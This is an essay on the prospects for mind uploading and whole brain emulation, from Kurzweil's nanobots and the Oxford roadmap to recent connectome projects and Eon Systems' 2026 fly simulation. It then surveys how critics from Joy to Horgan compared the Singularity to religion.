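In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil proposed scanning a living brain without surgery, using billions of robots the size of blood cells or smaller. These robots, which he called nanobots, would travel through the brain's capillaries, scan every neuron from close by and transmit the data by radio. He expected the technology in the late 2020s and considered the end of the 2030s a conservative date for the first successful upload. Nobody had built anything resembling these robots by late 2026.

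*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a "roadmap" based on techniques that already existed. It came out of a meeting at Oxford the year before, where Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, and Bostrom gathered specialists in brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. The roadmap has three stages. First, technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, slice it and photograph the slices through a microscope at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Software then traces every neuron and connection through the pictures and estimates from their appearance how each one behaves. Finally, a computer runs a model of all these parts together, linked to a simulated body and surroundings.

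Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Kurzweil has built something close to this diary model. He kept his late father's papers in the hope that an AI could one day recreate him, and with his daughter Amy he made a chatbot that answers questions in his father's own written words.

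The roadmap requires much less knowledge than Moravec's surgical scenario, which assumed a comprehensive understanding of how the brain is built. Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces thought, provided they knew how each small part responds to its neighbours.

Whole brain emulation only works if there is a level of detail below which everything can be left out. A programmer can copy the behaviour of an old computer by reproducing its logic and ignoring its electric currents. Nobody can do the same for a turbulent fluid, because its smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for the existence of a level below which detail can be ignored, and they concede that whole brain emulation is impossible if the brain lacks it.

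They listed eleven possible levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum states, and estimated the memory and computing power that a human brain would need at each. The dates below are the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough computing power. The first date assumes that the price of computing falls at the rate seen in supercomputers, and the second at the rate seen in ordinary commercial machines.

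| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | Position of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

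Most of the workshop's participants expected emulation to require a level of detail between levels 4 and 6. The computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million across that range, so errors in the individual estimates matter little by comparison. At level 4, for example, the roadmap's entries multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than the stated 10¹⁸, which would delay the projected dates by about four to six years.

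Sandberg and Bostrom also adjusted their estimates for a project with a billion dollars to spend. The adjusted dates for reaching 10¹⁸ calculations per second were about 2008 on the optimistic trend and 2023 on the cautious one. Frontier, an American government supercomputer that cost about $600 million, reached that speed in 2022, about a year before the cautious date.

The roadmap also ranks degrees of success, from a complete list of a brain's parts up to an emulation that behaves like one particular individual. Two further levels are an emulation with conscious experience and one that counts as a continuation of the original person, but Sandberg and Bostrom set these aside as too poorly understood. They listed "digital immortality" among the reasons for interest, provided someone could settle the worries about identity.

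### Whether the copy would be conscious

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, takes up both questions that the roadmap put aside. He treats them separately because an upload could be conscious without being the person who was scanned. On consciousness, he distinguishes biological theorists, who think that only living tissue can be conscious, from functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organization would be conscious too.

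Chalmers defends functionalism by considering Moravec's operation step by step. He assumes that each replacement part does exactly what the old part did, so the patient behaves normally throughout. If the finished upload is not conscious, consciousness must have vanished either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron, or some still smaller part, ended consciousness entirely, which he finds extremely unlikely. A gradual loss would mean that at some stage the patient might see in black and white or hear nothing, while sincerely insisting that their experience was normal. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that consciousness most likely remains throughout.

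A biological theorist can resist the last step. Chalmers stipulates that the signals stay the same, and what the patient says depends on those signals, so the patient would insist that all was well even if consciousness were fading. The argument makes fading consciousness look bizarre but does not rule it out. It also assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do. *Biostasis*, a survey of research on preserving people for later revival, describes a dispute about whether ordinary computers would be enough. Some researchers think the hardware itself would need parts that act on each other as neurons do.

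### Whether the copy would be you

Moravec thought that an upload, if conscious, would be the same person as the original. He rejected "body identity", the view that a person is a particular piece of matter, in favour of "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to a sentence, which remains the same sentence however many books print it. Kurzweil, who calls himself a patternist, used the image of water rushing past rocks in a stream, where the molecules change every instant but the shape of the flow remains. He pointed out that the body also replaces most of its particles over time.

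This view runs into difficulty when the scan leaves the original alive. Chalmers calls the one who still has the old body BioDave and the one who runs on the computer DigiDave. They share a past but can now have different thoughts in different places, so they are two people. They cannot both be identical to the original Dave, because they would then be identical to each other. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and his friends. Chalmers then asks why merely destroying the original should make DigiDave become Dave. If it does not, a destructive scan kills the patient and creates a replacement.

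Moravec accepted nearly all of this. In his view, two copies are one person at the instant of copying and then diverge, so destroying one immediately is no loss, but destroying one after a year of separate life is murder. He thought the fear anyone would feel at being the copy chosen for destruction was an evolutionary leftover from a time when each person had only one body. Kurzweil, however, granted that a copy made while he slept would not be him, and that killing him afterwards would end his life, however well the copy played his part. He relied instead on gradual replacement, which he thought no different in kind from the body's own renewal.

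Chalmers offers a parallel argument for optimism. Suppose surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, yet after 100 months none of his biological brain is left. If Dave survives that, he should also survive the same process spread over hours, minutes or seconds, and in the limiting case, all at once. This conclusion contradicts the one drawn from the case of the two Daves, so at least one of the arguments is wrong. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he says he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan and would choose gradual uploading if he could.

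Other philosophers have challenged his position from both sides. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods are equivalent with respect to identity, so anyone who would accept gradual replacement should accept scan-and-copy. Susan Schneider, who set out her objection most fully in *Artificial You* (2019), is pessimistic about both. She argues that having the same pattern cannot be enough to make two things the same person, because several copies could have it. She thinks a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as other objects do. A scan transfers only information about the patient, which a machine elsewhere uses to build something similar. She thinks gradual replacement raises the same problem with each piece replaced.

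Schneider also objects to calling the mind a program, because a program is an abstract thing, like an equation, and a person is not. Goldwater similarly argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. The leading theories of personal identity treat the mind as a particular thing. Chalmers does too, and Goldwater thinks his defence of uploading fails for that reason. Goldwater's condition seems to fit Moravec's view, since Moravec's comparison with a sentence already implies that a person can exist in many places at once.

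Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive being destroyed by a machine and rebuilt elsewhere out of new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 percent thought the person would survive and 31 percent thought the person would die. This matters for the promise of survival because nobody knows how to attempt gradual replacement, the form of uploading with the best philosophical support. It would require devices that take over from single neurons in a living brain, whereas the methods that neuroscientists are improving require a dead brain cut into very thin slices.

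### Hendricks and Nectome

Anyone who dies before uploading works would need their brain preserved until it does. In *The False Science of Cryonics*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2015, the McGill University neuroscientist Michael Hendricks argued against freezing the dead for later revival. Hendricks studies *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists had known the worm's complete wiring for some thirty years, but nobody could simulate its mind. Hendricks argued that a wiring diagram leaves out most of what is needed, including the chemical state of each connection, the activity of genes and the arrangement of molecules inside cells. He thought these details make one brain different from another, and that there was no hope of recovering them from frozen dead tissue. Even a perfect replica, he added, would be a new person whose experiences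 the original could not share.

His point about the worm is a strong objection to equating a person with a wiring diagram, but a weaker one to the Oxford roadmap, since most of its contributors expected to need more detail than that. It is still disputed whether a preserved brain holds the extra detail and whether any instrument could read it.

In March 2018 Antonio Regalado reported in the same magazine that a start-up called Nectome planned to preserve the brains of terminally ill customers for later uploading. The method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, fixes the brain with an embalming chemical before cooling it. Because decay sets in within minutes of death, Nectome planned to connect customers to a heart-lung machine and pump in the chemicals while they were still alive. Its co-founder Robert McIntyre compared the experience to physician-assisted suicide. Twenty-five people had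 each put down a refundable deposit of $10,000, including Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI.

McIntyre had good evidence for part of his claim. That same month the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity that promotes such research, gave him and his colleagues a prize for preserving a whole pig brain so well that its connections were visible under an electron microscope. But the result showed only that the structure survived. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the neuroscientist Edward Boyden had been working with Nectome on a federal grant, ended the arrangement in April. The institute said that neuroscientists did not know whether any method could preserve all the molecules involved in memory and the mind. Hendricks called the plan to leave banks of brains to future generations "comically arrogant".

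There is some evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a review that argues for the idea, points to operations in which surgeons cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops. The patients wake with their memories largely intact. Experimenters have also frozen worms that, once revived, still behaved as they had learned to. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes this result as unreplicated and warns against extending it from a worm's roughly 300 neurons to the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. In both cases, the animal's own nervous system started working again, so nobody had to work out from its structure what it remembered.

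### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists whether this could be done. Between August and October 2024 they wrote to people who had published on the physical traces of memory and to researchers who had presented work at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. They got 312 responses, 33 from the memory specialists (12.1 percent of those they reached) and 279 from the conference presenters (7.3 percent). About three quarters of respondents finished the questionnaire.

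The main question was how likely a brain preserved perfectly by Nectome's method would be to retain enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, and few respondents gave a figure near the median. Respondents gave a median probability of 40 percent for creating a whole brain emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory, rising to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells beforehand. Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons, but they did not agree on how fine a scan would have to be.

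There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to finish the survey, although the invitation described it only as being about the neuroscience of memory. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, a Swiss body that supports preserving people after death. The 33 memory specialists gave a lower median than the conference group, 30 percent against 50, though with so few of them the difference could be chance. The question also assumed flawless preservation, which is unlikely in practice. Even so, the survey is good evidence that some serious neuroscientists entertain the idea.

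Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked respondents when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The median respondent gave even odds of this happening by 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Kurzweil's date for emulating the human brain is more than eighty years earlier.

### Worm, fly and mouse

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They expected computing power and money for large scanning facilities to be the main limits on emulating a human brain. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor could simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and large clusters had run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. The difficulty now seemed to be that these models lacked data about how real neurons behave.

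In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton, published the first complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They set the strength of each link by the number of connections and guessed from its chemistry whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also fired, and most of the predictions they tested in living flies held up. That is striking for so crude a rule. But feeding is an instinct that flies share, and the model shows nothing about what a particular fly has learned.

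The largest mammalian project, MICrONS, reported its results in April 2025. Its researchers showed films to a mouse while recording about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex, then sliced up a cubic millimetre of the same tissue and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such matched data on activity and structure as exceptionally rare. The data for the cube took up 1.6 million gigabytes, and the cube was about one five-hundredth of the mouse's brain.

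Recording neurons' activity has improved more slowly than mapping their connections. No method has yet captured every impulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Electron microscopes, which produce the wiring diagrams, show little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a connection acts, and nobody can reliably infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape. Researchers hope to get around this with newer techniques such as expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can make out single connections and the labelled molecules around them. Hendricks's complaint about missing information has therefore held up rather well, though laboratories are now working on the problem.

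### The fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video that Futurism described as showing a crudely animated insect, controlled by a simulated brain with 125,000 neurons, stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. In its *Announcement* (2026), the company said it hoped next for an upload of a person good enough to be a "you" that was "free from illness and death" and could run faster than real time and keep up with AI. Moravec had promised much the same in 1989.

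Much of the criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said publicly that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, and Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the remark. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, conceded in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord, and asked how the brain could then be steering the legs. Eon explained in a later post that it had combined existing models. *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, published by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, called for agreed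 definitions and tests of success.

The most telling reply was an experiment described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers released a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, in which a network based on the worm's connectome controlled the body of a virtual fly. They had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for producing the desired behaviour. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Lifelike movement therefore does not prove that a model has captured the brain it is based on. A reviewer of the preprint for the journal *eLife* called Eon's use of "brain uploading" deceptive.

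Eon's simulated fly is based on a serious model of a real brain. But Eon did not show that the simulated fly remembered anything, and it could not have shown that the simulation reproduced a particular fly, because the model applies the same generic rule to every neuron of the scanned animal. On the Oxford roadmap's scale of success, the simulation falls well short of emulating an individual. The company's next target is a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons.

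### The distance to a human brain

The dates in this table are the survey's medians for a first emulation. The survey did not ask about flies.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 | 2045 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Complete since 2024 | – |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre in about 500 | 2065 |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre in about 1.2 million | 2125 |

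A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The cubic millimetre of human tissue in the last row came from a patient's cortex. A team from Harvard and Google published its map in 2024, and the images filled 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need about 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes, close to the 10²¹ that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the original worm. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and more tangled than a young fish's. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

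Kurzweil would answer that the cost per neuron has already fallen more than a hundredfold, partly because AI now does much of the tracing, and that smarter machines will bring it down the rest of the way. He may be right, but then uploading is not an independent reason to look forward to the Singularity, because whether it arrives within the lifetime of people now living depends largely on an intelligence explosion happening first. Kurzweil has made arrangements with Alcor, a cryonics organization in Arizona, in case he dies before then.

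## How the press and early critics came to call it a religion, 2000 to 2012

People were comparing these ideas to religion well before Kurzweil became famous. In March 1995 the British newspaper the *Observer* ran a cover story on the Extropians and introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". For the story, *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) visited a suburban flat in Los Angeles, where a young man who called himself Jay Prime Positive discussed what sort of body he wanted after uploading.

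The Extropians made similar jokes about themselves. *Godling's Glossary*, a humorous dictionary of transhumanist jargon, defined the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture". By December 1996, members of the Extropians' email list were arguing under the heading "Singularity-worship". In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky answered his critics, including More, by asking what they had done. He said his job was to concentrate on short-term, practical things, and that reviving the frozen dead could wait for "the Powers", meaning superhuman minds.

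In June 1999 the business magazine *Red Herring* published *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999), a review of Moravec's new book on robots and a book about Americans who expected the end of the world. Williams suggested that for many people the Singularity "maps straight onto" a need for religion and apocalypse built into the brain. If he was right, that would explain why people like the idea, but it would not count against it. His better objection was that many futures were possible and none looked inevitable.

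### The Rapture for nerds

The phrase that stuck, "the Rapture for nerds", is usually credited to the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) uses it to describe the Singularity. She is a soldier mocking people who uploaded themselves and left ordinary humanity behind. In the novel, however, the Singularity really happened, and the plot is about whether the uploaded people's successors are too dangerous to leave alive.

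Shalizi (1999), in the admiring review *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, repeated MacLeod's phrase, and most people soon changed "for" to "of". MacLeod may not have invented it. In Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, an online discussion, the British novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked the phrase up elsewhere, but Stross could not remember where.

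Stross and the Canadian writer Cory Doctorow did most to spread the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) lists two comic stories they wrote together, "Jury Service" (2002) and "Appeals Court" (2004), which they later republished as *The Rapture of the Nerds* and expanded into a novel. Neither meant the phrase as a simple insult: in the 2012 discussion Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence", and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". Stross was harder on his fellow novelists. Canavan (2008) quotes his complaint that they had misunderstood Vinge and used the Singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything".

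The joke describes uploading well, because a few people leave their bodies behind for a better life while everyone else stays, but it hardly applies to Good's argument about machines that design better machines, which doesn't involve anyone leaving. The novelist David Brin made a broader comparison in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies. He placed the Singularity in a long line of hopes, most of them spiritual, that people might rise to a higher state. He called the modern kind "techno-transcendentalism", and he meant it fairly kindly.

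### Joy's fear

The first critic to reach a large audience, Bill Joy, treated Kurzweil's ideas as a forecast rather than a religion. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with Searle when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument that he and Searle had been having on stage. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such talk as science fiction, but now he was hearing it from an inventor he respected.

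Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage argued that people would come to depend on machines so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He then read Moravec, who expected robots to squeeze biological humans out of existence in a free market, as North America's placental mammals had displaced South America's marsupials.

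Joy, a microprocessor designer, had expected Moore's law to run out in about 2010, but recent work on circuits made of single molecules had changed his mind. He now expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times more powerful than those of 2000, enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

Joy's main argument was that an engineered germ, a tiny robot or a self-reproducing machine can make more of itself, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large, closely guarded facilities, but he thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, so a small group or one disturbed person could do enormous damage. He also found little comfort in immortality, because he doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be that person, or even human.

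Joy's remedy was to give up some kinds of research altogether, which he called "relinquishment". Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and should be handled through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy had taken the believers more seriously than any other prominent outsider had, but *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the Extropians' website, accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about people who had been thinking about these dangers for years.

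### Lanier's creed

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, musician and virtual reality pioneer, attacked the belief itself. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the *Edge* site that autumn, Lanier (2000) listed six beliefs that made up the dogma he called "cybernetic totalism". By his account, its adherents hold that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience does not exist or does not matter. They also believe that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture, and that Moore's law will improve the quality of computing as well as the quantity. Finally, they expect computers to take control of life and matter soon, perhaps around 2020, after which being human will be impossible or unrecognizable.

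Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, the theological term for a doctrine of the last things. He thought the effort to prove that a computer could be conscious was "the modern version of proving God's existence". His most serious charge was political. He thought the ideology resembled Marxism in its claim to explain everything and its doctrine of "historical predestination", and that it was more likely to spread because believers were building the machines everyone used.

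Lanier thought the belief was already doing harm. He pointed out that a machine can pass Turing's test either by being clever or because the human judge has lowered their standards. His example was Americans who borrowed money they did not need so that a simple credit-rating program would rate them well. In his view, they made themselves stupid to make the software look smart. He believed that people who expected intelligent machines put up with bad programs more readily than others did.

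Lanier wrote that everyone draws a circle around the things that deserve empathy, and that no argument can settle where the line should go. He left computers outside his own circle, and said that this decision also rested "on my particular faith". This honest admission weakens his accusation, because if both sides of the dispute about machine consciousness rest on faith, pointing out the believers' faith does not show that they are wrong.

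Lanier's technical case did not depend on any of this, and he asked readers to judge it separately. He argued that hardware kept getting faster while software did not get much better. He had once owned a laptop that took an hour to index its files, and ten years later a far faster one needed all night. This was partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that read the disks. It was also because the work in many tasks grows faster than the input. A program that compares every file with every other makes 499,500 comparisons for a thousand files and 1,999,000 for two thousand. That is about four times as many, so a computer twice as fast takes about twice as long.

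Lanier also doubted that programs could improve themselves into something new. He argued that a layer of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, can adapt quickly to a new drug but would need ages to evolve into owls. He concluded that a Windows crash would probably stop any superintelligent robots that set out to destroy humanity.

Joy had also struggled for decades to write reliable programs, but he concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things and would lose control of what they built, whereas Lanier concluded that they would never build it. Later events support Lanier on ordinary software, which stayed fragile, but not on AI. He wrote that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write the program that would start the process. In the 2020s engineers got around this by training networks on examples, which was close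 to what he had ridiculed people for hoping.

The believers treated Lanier better than they had treated Joy. Kurzweil reprinted Lanier's essay on his own website, and in *One Half an Argument*, also on Edge, he agreed with him that subjective experience was real and important. Sandberg (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, told the Extropians' list that the essay was welcome in places because so much "badly thought out fluff" had been written about the technological end times, some of it by him. The novelist Neal Stephenson sided with Lanier when readers of the website Slashdot questioned him in 2004. *Neil Stephenson on the singularity* (apenwarr, 2012) reproduces his answer, in which he said that without useful software the hardware was only "a really complicated space heater".

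### Belief system, technical or spiritual

In 2005, the year *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Doctorow interviewed Kurzweil for the magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*. He opened *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* by saying that he could not tell whether the Singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one", though he thought it had all the trappings of the second. As he described it, people who kept themselves pure, lived right and belonged to a just society would see a moment of Rapture, when the flesh fell away and the soul rose to an immortal state. He had in mind *Fantastic Voyage*, which Kurzweil had just written with the physician Terry Grossman to help readers stay healthy until technology could make them immortal.

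Doctorow also had a technical objection. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* Kurzweil had suggested that programmers could use evolution to find the right model of a scanned brain. They would generate thousands of random programs, keep the ones that did the job best, mutate those, and repeat. This works well for a task such as sorting a list of numbers, because a computer can check whether the list is in order. Doctorow asked how a machine could check which of a trillion models was most like a conscious mind, or most like one particular person. Without such a check, the method can't determine which models to keep.

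"It is a sleight of hand," Kurzweil admitted, but he said that his new book replaced it with evidence about how the brain works, including mathematical models of a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions. He also said that the Singularity would be "gradual, smooth", with tiny robots first killing germs, then cancer cells, and only later helping with memory. The Rapture, by contrast, is supposed to be sudden. Doctorow came away undecided and suggested that the Singularity might be a mixture of science and spirituality.

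Other writers made the charge more briefly. In February 2005 the columnist Alex Beam wrote about Kurzweil in the *Boston Globe* under the headline "That Singularity Sensation". In May 2007 Brian O'Keefe profiled Kurzweil for *Fortune* and quoted Kapor, Kurzweil's opponent in the bet on the Turing test, who called the Singularity "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people". Intelligent design is the claim that living things show the work of a designer, and its advocates present it as science rather than religion. Kapor was accusing clever people of doing the same with the Singularity. He added that a religious impulse was behind the idea.

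Kapor's often-quoted remark contains no argument, but he had given reasons when he made the bet in 2002. He wrote that people understand the world through their bodies and emotions, and that much of what they know is never written down, so a machine that learned from text would be recognizable as one. The comics writer Warren Ellis relied only on the comparison to religion. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter, quotes his line that he could think of only one other science-fiction writer who had invented a religion, L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

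### Prophets who expect to be there

Kevin Kelly made the comparison easier to test in a March 2007 blog post, *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had noticed that several of her male colleagues hoped to upload their minds, and that each expected this to happen around the time he turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed something similar. Kelly proposed as a law that most hopeful predictions about future technology fall just inside the lifetime of the person who makes them. Preachers who announce that the Kingdom will come in their own lifetimes make the same kind of prediction.

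The predicted dates only partly fit the idea that forecasters of the Singularity hoped to live to see it. Good, born in 1916, expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1978, when he would be 61. Vinge, born in 1944, predicted one by 2030, when he would have been 85, but he feared what he was predicting. Kurzweil would be 81 in 2029, his date for human-level AI, which fits well. He would be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity, but an American man of his age in 2005 could expect to live only until about 2028. He would therefore live to see the Singularity only if his forecasts about medicine are also right.

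Stuart Armstrong and the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala later tested the law on a larger scale. In a 2012 paper they collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy. They found no sign that the dates clustered just before the predictor's death. The most common prediction put AI some 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made or how old the predictor was. This pattern is still a reason to distrust the forecasts, but it has little to do with a fear of dying. Kelly's law may hold for people who want to upload themselves, the group Maes noticed, but not for people who only expect human-level AI.

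The science writer Michael Shermer (2012), founder of *Skeptic* magazine, was similarly suspicious in *In the Year 9595*, his report on a New York conference that hundreds of believers had attended the previous October. He said that his alarm went off whenever a soothsayer wrote "himself and his generation into the forecast". He also cited the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who had told the meeting that nobody understood how even the worm *C. elegans* thinks. Shermer concluded that AI was centuries from matching human intelligence, a guess that looked far too cautious a dozen years later.

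One reader replied beneath the column that a person could find the Singularity plausible without following Kurzweil or believing his timetable. Rejecting the idea because of Kurzweil, he wrote, was like rejecting evolution because acquired characteristics are not inherited. The reply is a good one, because Kelly and Shermer had given reasons to doubt a date, which is only part of the hypothesis.

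### The conferences, the university and the government reports

The Singularity Summit gave reporters something to cover besides books. The Singularity Institute held the first one at Stanford in May 2006 and continued the series until 2012, in and around San Francisco and in New York. The first programme included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Doctorow, as well as two open critics, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In 2008 the institute invited the science journalist John Horgan to debate Kurzweil, and he later called the event a "revival meeting for the faithful", although revival meetings do not usually invite unbelievers to speak. Soon after the 2012 meeting, the institute handed the event over to Singularity University and dropped the word "Singularity" from its name.

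Singularity University was the more worldly of the two. Kurzweil founded it in 2009 with Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation for space travel and other inventions. It was on a NASA research site in California, and Google's founders helped set it up. Executives, doctors and investors paid up to $25,000 for its short courses on promising technologies, which did not lead to degrees.

Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man* first appeared in 2009. In it, Kurzweil says that thoughts of death bring him "profoundly sad and lonely feelings". Kurzweil also made a film of *The Singularity Is Near*, with appearances by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. When he toured with *Transcendent Man* in April 2011, about 700 people came to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. According to *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite*, a newspaper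 column written just before Easter, an organizer warned the staff that Kurzweil's fans "notoriously swarm the stage".

Some years earlier, in 2002, the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce had sponsored a report on a related idea, combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to improve human performance. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, thought the century might end in "world peace, universal prosperity, and evolution to a higher level of compassion". Bainbridge was a sociologist known for studying new religious movements.

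A study for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress went further in March 2007. It described the expected stages of nanotechnology, ending with the Singularity in 2020 and beyond. It stated that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point of almost infinite growth, a mistake Kurzweil had been careful to avoid. Yet such reports made it harder to dismiss the Singularity as the hobby of a few Californians, and Horgan and others were right to worry that officials might accept it without checking the argument.

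### The engineers' magazine

The period's most thorough discussion of the Singularity appeared in June 2008, in a special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. Its editors clearly had doubts, and Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, reminded readers how long people had yearned to escape death. But the issue also included articles by believers. Vinge listed signs that would show whether the Singularity was approaching. Robin Hanson argued that farming and industry had each suddenly made the economy grow much faster, and that cheap machine minds could do it a third time.

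Horgan's essay *The Consciousness Conundrum* contains the best-known statement of the religious comparison from these years: "The singularity is a religious rather than a scientific vision." He also quoted MacLeod's joke. Horgan found the wish to escape understandable in a world with so many problems, but he thought scientists and engineers should be solving those problems.

Most of the essay is about neuroscience. Horgan mainly argued that nobody knew the neural code, the rules by which patterns of electrical impulses in the brain carry thoughts and memories. Without the code, knowing how fast a brain calculates doesn't help anyone read what it is calculating. He added that the code might differ from person to person and keep changing as a person learns. This is a strong objection to copying a human mind, but a weaker one to building an intelligent machine another way.

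The physicist Richard Jones also gave technical reasons, although his title, *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture*, made the same joke. Kurzweil's plans for scanning brains and repairing bodies relied on rigid machines the size of molecules. Jones argued that inside the body, molecules would constantly knock such machines about and surfaces would stick together. He thought engineers would do better to imitate living cells, whose soft, flexible machinery makes use of this jostling, than to miniaturize factory machinery.

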